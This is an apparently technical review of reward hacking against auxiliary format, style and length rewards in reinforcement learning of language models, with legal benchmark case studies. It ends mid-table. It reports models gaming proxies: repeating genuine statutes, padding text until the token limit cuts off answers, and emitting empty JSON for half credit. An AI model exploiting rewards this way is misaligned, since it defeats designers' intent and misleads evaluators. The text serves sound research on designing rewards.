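# Proxy gaming of auxiliary format and style rewards in language model training

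## Primary rewards, auxiliary rewards and what counts as gaming

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The main reward usually depends on whether the answer is correct. Many developers add small extra rewards for side properties, such as tags in the right places, well-formed citations, a formal tone or a suitable length. Proxy gaming occurs when training raises one of these extra rewards without improving the quality it is meant to encourage, or while damaging it. For example, rewarding the share of a model's citations that are genuine statutes can teach the model to cite one genuine statute repeatedly.

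Most of the examples below come from law. Legal writing has many features that a program can count, and courts have already decided many of the cases, so their rulings provide answers to check against.

### From prompt to update

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from probabilities that it computes from the text so far. The model is called a policy when it is treated as a rule for producing outputs, and one complete answer sampled from it is called a rollout. Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first and trains the model to imitate written examples. Reinforcement learning provides prompts and scores, but no example answers to copy. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which every intermediate step earns zero and the finished answer receives one score.

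Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), one of the two methods that dominate current practice, turns scores into learning by comparison. For each prompt it samples a group of rollouts, scores them all, and computes an advantage for each one:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update makes a rollout's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning that it scored above its group's average, and less likely if its advantage is negative. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, so each training step used 512 scored answers. Two mechanisms restrain changes to the policy. Clipping limits how far an update can usefully change any token's probability, and a penalty grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of itself. The usual measure of that drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which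 is zero when two policies assign identical probabilities.

Suppose that only the first of four rollouts on one legal question is correct, and that the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The squared distances from the mean add up to 0.75, so the standard deviation is √(0.75 ÷ 4) = 0.433. The correct rollout therefore has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58.

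Dividing by four follows the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). The sample formula divides by three, which makes the standard deviation 0.5 and the advantages 1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention, the group size and how varied the rewards are. With groups of four, the sample formula makes every advantage 13 per cent smaller, so comparing two training runs requires knowing which formula each one used.

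### Why designers add rewards

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, split the training reward into two roles. A primary reward corresponds directly to the final evaluation, such as accuracy. An auxiliary reward is a training signal for something else, such as output format or language style. The total is

R = R_primary + α₁R₁ + α₂R₂ + …

where each R₁, R₂ and so on is an auxiliary reward, and each α is a switch that is either 1 (on) or 0 (off). Other designers replace the switches with fixed weights.

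The most practical reason for an auxiliary reward is to train the model to put its answer where a checker can find it. DeepSeek's maths checker, for example, requires the final result in a specified place, such as inside a box. DeepSeek says the purpose of its format reward is to separate the reasoning from the answer with tags, so that readers can see and study the reasoning. It gave this reward the same weight as the accuracy reward.

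Auxiliary rewards also affect training when feedback is sparse. If all four rollouts in the group above were wrong, every reward would equal the mean, every advantage would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. If a designer adds a small bonus for correct tags and two of the four rollouts earn it, the group produces an update again, but the policy learns only to use the tags and nothing about law. The update can also be larger than the small bonus suggests, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This division also causes a problem when a designer combines several rewards.

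In their survey, Yang and colleagues list response length, format, style, grammar and readability among the usual targets of auxiliary rewards. In classical reinforcement learning, auxiliary rewards are supposed to speed up learning without much changing which policy is best. Yang and colleagues warn that each added reward also gives the policy a new way to exploit the reward system, and that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they offer fewer ways to do so.

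Some auxiliary rewards may be unnecessary. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate DeepSeek's model, reports that models trained on accuracy alone, with well-designed prompts, still learned the desired format quickly. This makes sense where the checker extracts the answer from the tags, because a rollout with broken tags already loses the accuracy reward.

### Two legal recipes

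Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unilaw-R1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Chinese legal examination questions with three rewards:

- Accuracy pays 1 if the text between the answer tags agrees with the reference answer, and 0 otherwise.
- Format pays 1 if the opening and closing tags for reasoning and answer each appear exactly once with nothing outside them, and 0 otherwise.
- Legal validity pays 2, 1 or 0, depending on how far another language model judges the reasoning to be consistent with the standard legal answer. The grading instructions also cover syllogistic structure and formal citation.

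The weights are 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 each for format and legal validity. Legal validity is scored up to 2, so it can add 0.2, twice as much as format. A perfect rollout scores 1.2. A wrong answer scores at most 0.3 and a right one at least 0.9, so right answers always outrank wrong ones within a group. Legal validity is hard to classify as primary or auxiliary. It grades reasoning and presentation, which suggests an auxiliary reward, but it compares them with the correct legal answer, so it partly measures what the designers ultimately want.

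*LexPro-1.0 Technical Report* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a rather different approach, used for a family of models for Chinese prosecutors. The team had millions of legal documents but few labels, and considered labelling the documents impractical, so they built a rule-based system with two types of reward. The model gets format rewards for using the layout that a task requires. A criminal record form, for example, must set out the defendant, the facts of the crime and the evidence. The model gets process rewards for intermediate steps. To find the amount involved in a series of robberies, it should count the incidents, list what the robber took in each, value each item and add up the total.

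Chen and colleagues list no separate reward for a correct final answer, so the process reward has to encourage correctness, and how well it does so depends on what its rules check. A rule that checked only whether the four steps were present would give full reward to a tidy calculation with the wrong total. The design responds to a common problem, which is that many legal tasks have plenty of documents but few verified answers.

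### Defining gaming

A proxy is a measurable quantity that a designer rewards in place of the real goal. Proxy gaming, also called reward hacking, means raising the proxy without advancing the goal, or while harming it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. High proxy scores go with real quality early in training, but optimisation then pushes the policy towards unusual outputs for which high scores no longer indicate quality.

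Some definitions are stricter. Wang and colleagues require the true objective to get worse as the proxy improves. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) is more precise and counts a policy optimised for the proxy as reward hacking when its true reward falls below that of the base policy used for comparison. This definition is easy to test, but it misses a model that learns to pad its answers with repeated citations while its accuracy stays the same, even though the reward has failed to produce the property the designer wanted. The wider definition is more useful for judging a training run.

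*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines when a proxy is safe however strongly it is optimised. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. Otherwise it is unhackable, and an increase in the proxy never comes with a decrease in the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable. Cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2, so the proxy ranks the two in the wrong order. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot always either cleans a room or leaves it alone. It becomes hackable if the robot can act at random, because cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 and is worth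 1, while cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, scores 0.5 and is worth 0.5.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the general result that, on a sufficiently rich set of policies, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that are constant, which provide no training signal. Useful unhackable proxies do exist on a finite list of policies, given a mild geometric condition. But training can shift a language model's token probabilities by tiny amounts, so its possible policies are much closer to the rich set than to a finite list.

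Unilaw-R1's weights illustrate this for a mixed reward. Suppose two policies have the same legal validity score. One answers 60 per cent of questions correctly and formats 20 per cent of its outputs properly, for an average of 0.54 + 0.02 = 0.56. The other answers 52 per cent correctly and formats everything properly, for 0.468 + 0.1 = 0.568. The less accurate policy gets the higher total reward, even though every right answer scores above every wrong one. The theorem does not establish whether training would ever move from one policy to the other. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative because it requires only that such a pair exists, however unlikely training is to find it.

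### The over-optimisation curve

The classic measurement of what training finds is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgments were too expensive to collect in bulk, so the OpenAI researchers used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

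The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score continued to climb. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold score:

- For reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)
- For best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score: R = d(α − βd)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score improves at the start, and β sets how fast over-optimisation reduces that gain. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n formula gives a gold score that peaks at 1 when d = 2 and returns to zero at d = 4. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores. A KL penalty acted like early stopping, limiting how far the policy moved along the curve without changing the curve itself, although Gao and colleagues suspected that this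 result was sensitive to their settings.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adds the missing dependence on data. If M is the number of comparisons used to build the proxy and K is the KL budget, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit that data places on the gain by a factor of only about 1.4. Once K exceeds about log M, increasing it further risks over-optimisation for little extra gain.

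A tag checker is a fixed rule that uses no preference data, so these formulas do not apply to it directly. The rise and fall is more general, however. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments, some with hand-written rewards, in which the true reward rose with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed.

### Four outcomes

Once training has raised an auxiliary reward, a designer will find the run in one of four situations.

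In a *shared gain*, the auxiliary and primary measures both rise. Hu and colleagues found one when they rewarded a model for statute authenticity, the share of its statute citations that match real provisions. They started with a supervised model and trained it on a schedule that switches the auxiliary reward off once it stops helping. Authenticity rose from 0.542 to 0.761. Law, which measures how well the cited statutes match those the real court applied, rose modestly from 0.667 to 0.681.

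In an *empty gain*, the auxiliary score rises without a matching improvement in the property it is meant to measure, and the primary measure stays flat. The same experiment produced one when the researchers left the authenticity reward on throughout ordinary GRPO training. Authenticity rose sharply to 0.934, while Law reached only 0.669. The policy was repeating genuine citations, which lowered the share of invented ones. A flat primary measure alone does not prove gaming. If a format reward produces valid output files and accuracy stays the same, the reward has done what it was designed to do.

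In a *shortcut loss*, which is worse, the auxiliary score rises through a shortcut while the primary measure falls. When Sahoo and Shenk (2026) rewarded only legal-sounding text in *Better Call Reward*, accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 0.500 to 0.072.

In a *trade-off*, the primary measure also falls, but it falls because the two goals conflict. DeepSeek's model tended to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning, so the company added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language. Performance dipped slightly, but the company kept the reward because people find the result more readable.

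Only the empty gain and the shortcut loss are gaming, since in both the auxiliary score rose without an improvement in what it was meant to measure. In a trade-off, that improvement was real, and the designer has to decide whether the drop in the primary reward is acceptable. If the model took a shortcut, the auxiliary reward needs to be fixed or removed. Distinguishing a shortcut loss from a trade-off requires reading the outputs, because in both cases the auxiliary reward rises and the primary reward falls.

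### The legal benchmarks

Most of the legal measurements come from three benchmarks. In *ChJGBench*, the source of the Law score, a model writes the reasoning and ruling of a Chinese judgment from the facts of the case. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2026) built it from 3,462 real civil, criminal and administrative judgments and grade the results with 13 types of metric. LawBench tests a broad range of Chinese legal skills through separate tasks, including predicting the applicable article of law, the charge and the sentence. LegalBench contains 162 tasks, including spotting legal issues, applying rules and drawing conclusions. Sahoo and Shenk's model collapsed on yes-or-no questions taken from it.

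## How rewarding legal-sounding text destroyed accuracy

Sahoo and Shenk produced this collapse by rewarding a model only for sounding like a lawyer. A program compared every training answer with the correct one and logged the result, but the result did not affect the model's updates. The run is therefore the limiting case of an auxiliary reward, with no primary reward beside it. It shows the direction in which a style reward moves a model when no other reward opposes it, but not how much harm a small style bonus would do next to a large accuracy reward.

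### The training run

The model was Qwen3-8B, which is open and has 8 billion parameters. The questions came from 16 LegalBench tasks on subjects such as hearsay, personal jurisdiction and consumer contracts. The prompt told the model to read a scenario, answer the question and finish with exactly "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". GRPO training used 476 questions, with eight rollouts per question and four passes through the data, for a total of about 15,000 rollouts of at most 256 tokens each.

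The reward counted citations, legal jargon and words. To put the three counts on one scale, Sahoo and Shenk measured each on 24 rollouts from the starting model. They then expressed every later count as a number of standard deviations above or below that baseline, with a maximum of three either way. The reward was

reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × jargon + 0.3 × length

Nothing in this formula depends on whether the answer is right, or on whether the text contains an answer at all.

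The baseline average of 0.25 citations per rollout comes from only six citations, and the starting model later averaged only 0.056 on the test questions. The value assigned to each citation therefore depends on a handful of examples.

Sahoo and Shenk tested the model before and after training on 320 new questions, 20 from each task:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.500 | 0.072 |
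| Answer rate | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy when answered | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Citations per output | 0.056 | 0.609 |
| Legal terms per output | 0.094 | 1.075 |
| Words per output | 107 | 193 |

All three rewarded features rose, but accuracy fell on every task and reached zero on nine of them. The fall began early. On a separate set of 84 questions, accuracy dropped from 0.500 at step 15 of 476 to 0.333 by step 45.

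On one contracts question, the model's whole output before training was "Answer: Yes", which was correct. After training, it wrote 203 words explaining that an unenforceable clause does not invalidate the rest of an agreement, but gave no answer. The text contained no citations and none of the jargon on the list, so it was rewarded only for its length.

### Splitting accuracy in two

An output can count as correct only if the checker finds an answer in it, so accuracy is a product:

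accuracy = answer rate × accuracy when answered

Accuracy is the answer rate multiplied by the share of given answers that are correct. It was 0.900 × 0.556 = 0.500 before training and 0.109 × 0.657 = 0.072 afterwards. If only the answer rate had changed, accuracy would have ended at 0.109 × 0.556 = 0.061. The missing answers therefore account for the whole fall, and the rise in the share of correct answers added back about 0.01.

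That rise is weak evidence that the model kept its legal ability, let alone improved it. The trained model got 23 of 35 answers right, and the 95 per cent confidence interval of 49 to 79 per cent includes the 50 per cent expected from guessing. On the set of 84 questions, it answered only five and got one right. The starting model also did little better than guessing, with 160 of 288 answers correct, so it had little skill to lose.

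The 35 answers are also an unrepresentative sample. Eighteen of them came from two tasks, one on consumer contracts and one on whether a court is overruling an earlier case. Weighted to the same mix of tasks, the starting model's accuracy is 0.586. The change in mix therefore explains about three of the ten points, and the rest amounts to two or three extra correct answers.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a maths run. The developers split accuracy into the share of outputs that finish within the token limit and the accuracy of those that finish. In one variant they removed unfinished outputs from the update, so overrunning the limit carried no penalty. Accuracy among finished outputs rose, but more outputs overran and overall accuracy fell. The developers called this a form of reward hacking.

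The two factors can also move the other way. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) rewarded a small model on counting problems for stating a final answer within the limit, whether or not the answer was right. The share of sampled outputs with an answer line rose from 77 to 99 per cent, and accuracy on sampled outputs rose from 42.5 to 60.3 per cent. But when the model always chose its most probable next token, accuracy fell from 67.3 per cent before training to 63.7 per cent after. This was a single run, and the drop is small for 300 questions. Even so, the answer rate alone would have suggested a much better model.

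### A learned habit or a truncated answer

The missing answers have two possible explanations. The policy may have learned to avoid giving an answer, and would omit it even with plenty of room. Or it may still produce answers, but write so much first that the 256-token limit cuts them off. The training logs make the second explanation plausible. Average output length rose from 136 tokens at step 5 to 250 over the second half of training, and ended at exactly 256. Because the prompt puts the answer last, cutting off an overlong output removes the answer.

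A workshop abstract by Sahoo and Shenk favoured the first explanation and called the collapse "strategic". Their full paper keeps both open.

Truncation alone can certainly do this much damage. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, gave the same base model, with no further training, school maths problems and a 256-token limit. It scored 87.5 per cent when it answered directly. When it wrote out long reasoning first, it scored 18.0 per cent, and the limit cut off 98.6 per cent of its outputs. Their general formula is

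accuracy = F × a + (1 − F) × b

where F is the share of outputs that finish, a is the accuracy of those outputs and b is the accuracy of the rest. At a 512-token limit, 37.4 per cent finished and 99.0 per cent of those were right. The checker could still find a correct number in 31.8 per cent of the unfinished ones, so accuracy was 0.374 × 0.990 + 0.626 × 0.318 = 0.569. In the legal run b was zero, because a text without an answer line never counted as correct.

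The policy may also have learned to omit the answer line, even though the reward never penalised answers. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If two rollouts contain equal numbers of citations and legal terms, but one answers and stops after 107 words while the other runs to the length limit, the longer one scores higher. The update then makes all the tokens of the shorter one less likely, including its answer line, even though that line didn't lower the score. After enough such updates, the policy might stop writing the line altogether.

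A reward can instead teach a model to abstain mainly on hard questions. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) trained a model on logic puzzles with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering whenever the chance of being right is below λ ÷ (1 + λ), which is one half when λ is 1. With λ between 1 and 5, the model abstained on 5 to 10 per cent of easy puzzles and 60 to 95 per cent of hard ones. With λ at 20, it abstained on all of them.

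The legal model, by contrast, did not answer more often on easier tasks. On one task about diversity jurisdiction (whether a federal court can hear a dispute between citizens of different states), it was right 85 per cent of the time before training but answered only 10 per cent of the questions afterwards. On a causality task, it was right 30 per cent of the time before training and answered 30 per cent of the questions afterwards. This counts against the explanation that the model withholds answers when unsure, but is consistent with a habit of not answering regardless of difficulty.

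Sahoo and Shenk suggest running the trained model again with a larger token limit to separate the two explanations, but they leave this test for future work. A limit of 1,000 tokens would be ample, since the length reward stops growing at about 308 words, or roughly 400 tokens. If most outputs then ended with an answer, truncation would explain the missing answers. If they came to a natural end without one, the model had learned not to answer. If the model kept writing until it reached the new limit, the question would remain open.

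A low answer rate at the larger limit would need careful interpretation, because the limit used in training can change how a model behaves when it has more tokens. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths with a limit of about 4,000 tokens and no reward for unfinished answers. At that limit, it beat its starting version by 34.8 percentage points on competition problems. When both versions could use 64,000 tokens, it trailed by 30.2 points, because it still wrote only about 5,000 tokens on average while the starting version wrote 27,000. That model had learned to finish early, the opposite of what happened in the legal run, but in both cases the training limit could still affect outputs after the designer lifted it.

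A second test is to force an answer. The tester stops the text at the limit, adds a cue such as "Answer:" and lets the model write a few more tokens. When Zavidnyi and colleagues did this to an untrained model at 4,000 tokens, its accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose by 56.2 points. *ThinkBit* (2026), a study of compressed models, says that forcing an answer "separates finishing a trace from solving the problem". One of its models scored 39.0 per cent on maths problems and another scored 27.8 per cent, but the gap almost disappeared when both had to answer.

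Forcing the legal model to answer would produce 320 answers instead of 35 and shrink the margin of error on its accuracy among answered questions from about 15 points to about 5. This would test whether the model can still pick the right answer, but not whether it would have given one unprompted, so the larger limit is also needed.

### Is never answering optimal?

Sahoo and Shenk also give a proof that never answering is the optimal response to their reward. It assumes that the model can write equally long text, with as many citations and as much jargon, whether or not it adds an answer line. Adding or omitting the line therefore changes none of the counted features, so a policy that never answers earns at least as much as any policy with the same average features. It earns strictly more than a policy that sometimes gives terse answers, because terse answers score low on length, citations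 and jargon.

The first step of the proof shows only that a policy that always answers at the end of a long, citation-filled text earns the same reward as one that writes such a text and never answers. The second step is about length, since a terse refusal to answer would lose as much reward as a terse answer. The proof does establish that the reward does not favour answering. If anything, the KL penalty would break the tie in favour of answering, because the starting model answered 90 per cent of the time and dropping the answer line moves the policy away from that model.

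The assumption is also slightly false because the word counter includes the answer line. In the paper's example, "Answer: Yes" has a length of two words. If there is room for more words, adding an answer therefore raises the reward slightly, so never answering is not optimal.

Sahoo and Shenk argue that the token limit reverses this, because once an output fills the limit, an answer line uses tokens that could have earned length reward. But the answer line earns length reward too, so the net loss is only a word or so.

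### What an answer costs

The size of that loss follows from the reward formula. The length reward increases up to 308 words, three standard deviations above the mean of 108, so one standard deviation is (308 − 108) ÷ 3 ≈ 67 words. With a weight of 0.3, each word adds 0.3 ÷ 67 ≈ 0.0045 to the reward. Even if the answer line added nothing, giving up two words of prose for it would lower the reward by only about 0.01. The reward from citations and jargon varies much more than that from one rollout to the next, so the policy could hardly have learned from this loss.

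Stopping early lowers the reward much more. An output that answers and ends at 107 words, the average before training, earns about 0.39 less than one that runs to 193 words. This supports the view that the answers disappeared because of pressure to write more, rather than any direct pressure against answering.

Sahoo and Shenk propose fixes that involve far larger numbers than 0.01, including a correctness reward with a weight above about 2 and a penalty of at least 0.5 for giving no answer. The sizes differ because they correspond to different comparisons. A weight of 2 is needed for a bare "Answer: Yes" to roughly match the score of a typical output from late in training, since the bare answer scores about −1.1 and the typical output about 1.0. Length accounts for about 0.86 of this 2.1 gap, and citations and jargon account for the rest.

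Even a weight of 2.1 is enough only if the bare answer is certain to be correct. The proposed correctness reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. With weight w and a chance p of being right, answering earns w(2p − 1) on average. If answering also costs s in lost style reward, it pays only when

p > ½ + s ÷ 2w

| How the model answers | Style reward lost | Chance of being right needed when w = 2.1 |
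|---|---|---|
| Gives up the last two words of a full-length text | 0.01 at most | 50% |
| Stops at 107 words instead of 193 | 0.39 | 59% |
| Writes only "Answer: Yes" | 2.1 | 100% |

The starting model was right 55.6 per cent of the time when it answered. At that rate, even a correctness weight of 2.1 would be slightly too small to make up for the style reward lost by stopping at its old length. A weight of 0.1 would be enough to favour a long text that ends with an answer just inside the limit. A designer who wants short answers therefore needs a much larger correctness weight, or lower style weights, than one who only wants an answer somewhere in the text.

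The penalty for no answer works differently, because the policy can avoid it by giving any answer, right or wrong. At 0.5, it exceeds the 0.39 lost by stopping at the old average length but is far less than the 2.1 lost by giving a two-word answer. It needs no answer key, which is useful where verified answers are scarce, but it also rewards guessing, much as Chaudhry's reward did. Mohamadi and colleagues set their equivalent penalty at half the penalty for a wrong answer and applied it to outputs that overran the limit. They did not penalize "I don't know", so their model could decline to answer without penalty if it said so explicitly.

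Two further proposals require few resources and deal with the token limit directly. The first is to ask for the answer before the analysis. The limit then can't cut off the answer, but the analysis can't improve it either, because a model writes its tokens in order. The second, from Nie and colleagues, avoids this problem by giving the reasoning and the answer separate token allowances. On 500 competition maths problems, a method built on this idea scored 74.0 per cent, against 71.0 for ordinary reasoning with a 4,096-token limit.

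The other option is to stop rewarding length well before the limit. In the legal run, a length reward that levelled off at 150 words, or about 200 tokens, would have left more than 50 tokens for a conclusion, with no extra length reward for filling them.

Auxiliary rewards can reduce accuracy even when correctness carries substantial weight. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried a maths reward that added the fraction of the token limit used to a correctness reward of 1. By step 54, the limit was cutting off 52.9 per cent of outputs, and accuracy had fallen badly. An output that stops halfway has an expected reward of 0.5 plus its chance of being right, while one that runs into the limit earns 1 for length alone. Running to the limit therefore earns a higher expected reward than stopping halfway on any problem where the model has less than an even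 chance of being right. Xin and colleagues replaced this with a length reward that peaks at half the limit and then falls, which kept truncation low.

*DAPO* (2025) describes a related remedy, which adds a penalty for overlong outputs to the correctness reward. This penalty can hurt performance later. When Zavidnyi and colleagues used one with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, their model scored 28.8 points below its starting version at 64,000 tokens, compared with 22.3 points below without the penalty.

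### How far the result reaches

Sahoo and Shenk trained one model, with one random seed and one set of reward weights. The fall from 288 answers to 35 is far too large to result from the choice of test questions, but one run is not enough to estimate how often training would end this way. Different weights would change the balance between length, citations and jargon.

The token limit may matter as much as any of these. With a limit of 512 tokens, an answer of 308 words, the length at which extra words stop earning reward, would have fit with about 100 tokens to spare. If truncation caused the collapse, the same reward might have produced long, citation-heavy answers that still ended in yes or no, with accuracy close to its starting level.

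## Rewarding structure: tags, schemas and answer formats

The legal model lost its accuracy because its outputs no longer contained an answer line, and a reward for that line might have prevented the loss. But a format reward is also a proxy, and designers have other ways to get well-formed output. They can ask for the format in the prompt, fine-tune the model on examples, or restrict decoding to valid output.

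### Deciding whether to use a format reward

A designer can start by prompting the untrained model and counting how often it complies. The rate varies widely. Xin and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter maths model, to put its final answer in a box (a LaTeX command that frames an expression), and it did so properly in 87.3 per cent of its outputs. In a small 2026 experiment, a general model with 0.5 billion parameters put its answer in the requested tags only about 40 per cent of the time, even though the prompt included an example.

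Constrained decoding gives a stronger guarantee by blocking, at each step, every token that would break a given schema. Any output that finishes within the token limit can therefore be parsed, though its contents may still be wrong. A designer can constrain only the answer and leave the reasoning free. If training also uses constrained decoding, every finished rollout gets the same format score, so a format reward adds almost no training signal under GRPO.

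Fine-tuning can work as well as a format reward, depending on the examples. Xin and colleagues trained the maths model in four ways, for 100 steps each, and tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Training | Well-formed answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 61.7% |
| GRPO, format reward only | 96.3% | 70.1% |
| GRPO, accuracy reward only | 95.0% | 74.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own well-formed outputs | 95.0% | 71.3% |
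| Fine-tuning on reference solutions | 88.7% | 51.3% |

Fine-tuning on the model's own well-formed outputs matched training with the format reward, but fine-tuning on reference solutions barely improved the format and lowered accuracy by ten points.

The accuracy reward also taught the format without a separate format reward, as it did in the replications of DeepSeek's model. Whether this happens depends on how the checker finds the answer. In one run of the 0.5-billion-parameter experiment, the accuracy reward counted only answers inside the tags, and the share of outputs with proper tags rose from 41.7 to 89.0 per cent. In another, the reward accepted the right number anywhere in the text, and the share fell from 39.0 to 6.2 per cent.

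A model learns little from a strict checker if it almost never produces the required format. Suppose that 5 per cent of outputs have proper tags and 24 per cent of those have correct answers, so 1.2 per cent of rollouts earn the accuracy reward. With eight rollouts per question, and questions of equal difficulty, only 1 − 0.988⁸ = 9 per cent of groups contain a rewarded rollout. A format reward would produce an update in 34 per cent of groups. If 42 per cent of outputs had proper tags, 57 per cent of groups would contain a rewarded rollout even without a format reward.

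A format reward is most useful when the model rarely produces the format or when the checker accepts answers anywhere in the output. It is also useful when the designer wants structure the checker never reads, such as a block of reasoning before the answer.

### A strict tag check and a graded JSON check

Hu and colleagues use a reward of each kind for their legal model. Their tag reward is all-or-nothing, like Unilaw-R1's, and requires exactly one reasoning block followed by one answer block and nothing else. Requiring a single answer block prevents the model from giving several answers and leaving the checker to find the right one. The rule does not check what the blocks contain, so a single word of reasoning satisfies it.

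Their other structural reward applies to the text inside the answer block, which must be in JSON, a format that stores data as named fields. A schema lists the required fields and the type of data in each one. The reward is

- 1 if the JSON is valid and every required field is present with the right type
- 0.5 if the JSON is valid but a required field is missing or has the wrong type
- 0 if the JSON is invalid or the output has no single answer block.

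Suppose a sentencing task requires the charge as text and the prison term in months as a number. The answer `{"charge": "theft", "months": 8}` earns 1. Writing "eight" instead of `8` earns 0.5, and leaving out the closing brace earns 0. If the court convicted the defendant of fraud and imposed 30 months, the first answer still earns 1, because the schema only specifies the type of each value.

Half credit helps early in training. If two of four rollouts produce valid but incomplete JSON and two produce invalid JSON, they score 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and their advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. A binary reward for complete answers would score all four at 0, so the group would produce no update.

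Half credit also creates a safe option. An empty object, `{}`, is valid JSON with every field missing, so it always earns 0.5. If real attempts complete the schema 20 per cent of the time, break the syntax 30 per cent of the time and otherwise earn half credit, their average reward is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45. The empty object scores higher whenever attempts break the syntax more often than they complete the schema. An accuracy reward counters this, because an empty object never contains the right answer.

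Hu and colleagues' ablation doesn't isolate the effect of either check. With all six auxiliary rewards active throughout training, the model averaged 0.7671 on Chinese judgments, compared with 0.7684 with the primary reward alone. The model had already learned to produce structured outputs during supervised fine-tuning, so it may have had little left to learn from these two checks.

### Opposite results from format-only training

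Two experiments that rewarded format alone reached opposite results for accuracy.

Xin and colleagues gave their maths model a reward of 1 for any valid mathematical expression in the answer box, whether or not it was correct. Over roughly the first 15 steps, the model's accuracy rose as fast as that of a model rewarded for correct answers, and those steps produced more than 85 per cent of the total gain. Accuracy then levelled off and had barely changed after 100 steps. Average accuracy on three maths benchmarks rose from 36.6 to 51.6 per cent, compared with 53.0 per cent for the model rewarded for correct answers.

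In the 0.5-billion-parameter experiment, the model trained on school maths problems and received reward only for including answer tags. The share of outputs with proper tags rose from 43.8 to 100 per cent, while accuracy fell from 22.8 to 2.5 per cent. This was a single run, but accuracy fell too far and too steadily for sampling error to explain it.

| | Maths model | General model |
|---|---|---|
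| Parameters | 7 billion | 0.5 billion |
| Format rewarded | Valid expression in a box | Answer tags |
| Problems per training step | 128 | About 1 |
| Token limit | 3,072 | 512 |
| How the test finds the answer | Answer-extraction library | Last number in the output |
| Accuracy | Rose | Collapsed |

The number of steps doesn't explain the difference. By step 20, the general model's tag use had reached 97 per cent, about as quickly as the maths model learned its format, and its accuracy had already dropped to 6.0 per cent. But the maths model's steps were much larger. At each one it learned from 1,024 rollouts, eight for each of 128 problems, while the general model saw only 100 problems in its whole run. Small batches make updates noisier, which may have made it easier for the general model to learn a bad behaviour.

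The two results differ partly because the tests find answers differently. If malformed answers never counted as correct, the maths model was right in 71 per cent (61.7 ÷ 87.3) of its well-formed outputs on MATH500. At that rate, raising the share of well-formed outputs from 87.3 to 96.3 per cent would lift accuracy from 61.7 to 68.1 per cent with no improvement in the maths. That accounts for 6.4 of the 8.4 points gained. The general model could gain nothing this way, because its test already accepted untagged answers. If that test had counted only tagged answers, the general model would have started at about 10 per cent instead of 22.8, but its accuracy would almost certainly still have fallen.

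The starting model probably matters more. Because GRPO reinforces a rollout as a whole, a format reward should raise accuracy if well-formed rollouts already tend to be more accurate than malformed ones. The untrained maths model often wrote the box command repeatedly. This repetition disappeared within 15 steps and outputs became shorter, so the format reward seems to have favoured solutions that reached an answer and stopped. The model also had unused ability. With 64 attempts per problem, it could solve 94.0 per cent of MATH500 both before and after training.

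The general model, by contrast, was slightly less accurate when it used the tags. Before training, about 24 per cent of its tagged outputs had the right answer in the tags, while about 28 per cent of its untagged outputs were right. That gap is too small to cause a collapse, but it meant that rewarding the format would not tend to raise accuracy.

Xin and colleagues' other models show how much the result depends on the starting point. The last column gives the gain from the format reward as a share of the gain from the accuracy reward:

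| Starting model | Before | Format reward | Accuracy reward | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.1 | 87% |
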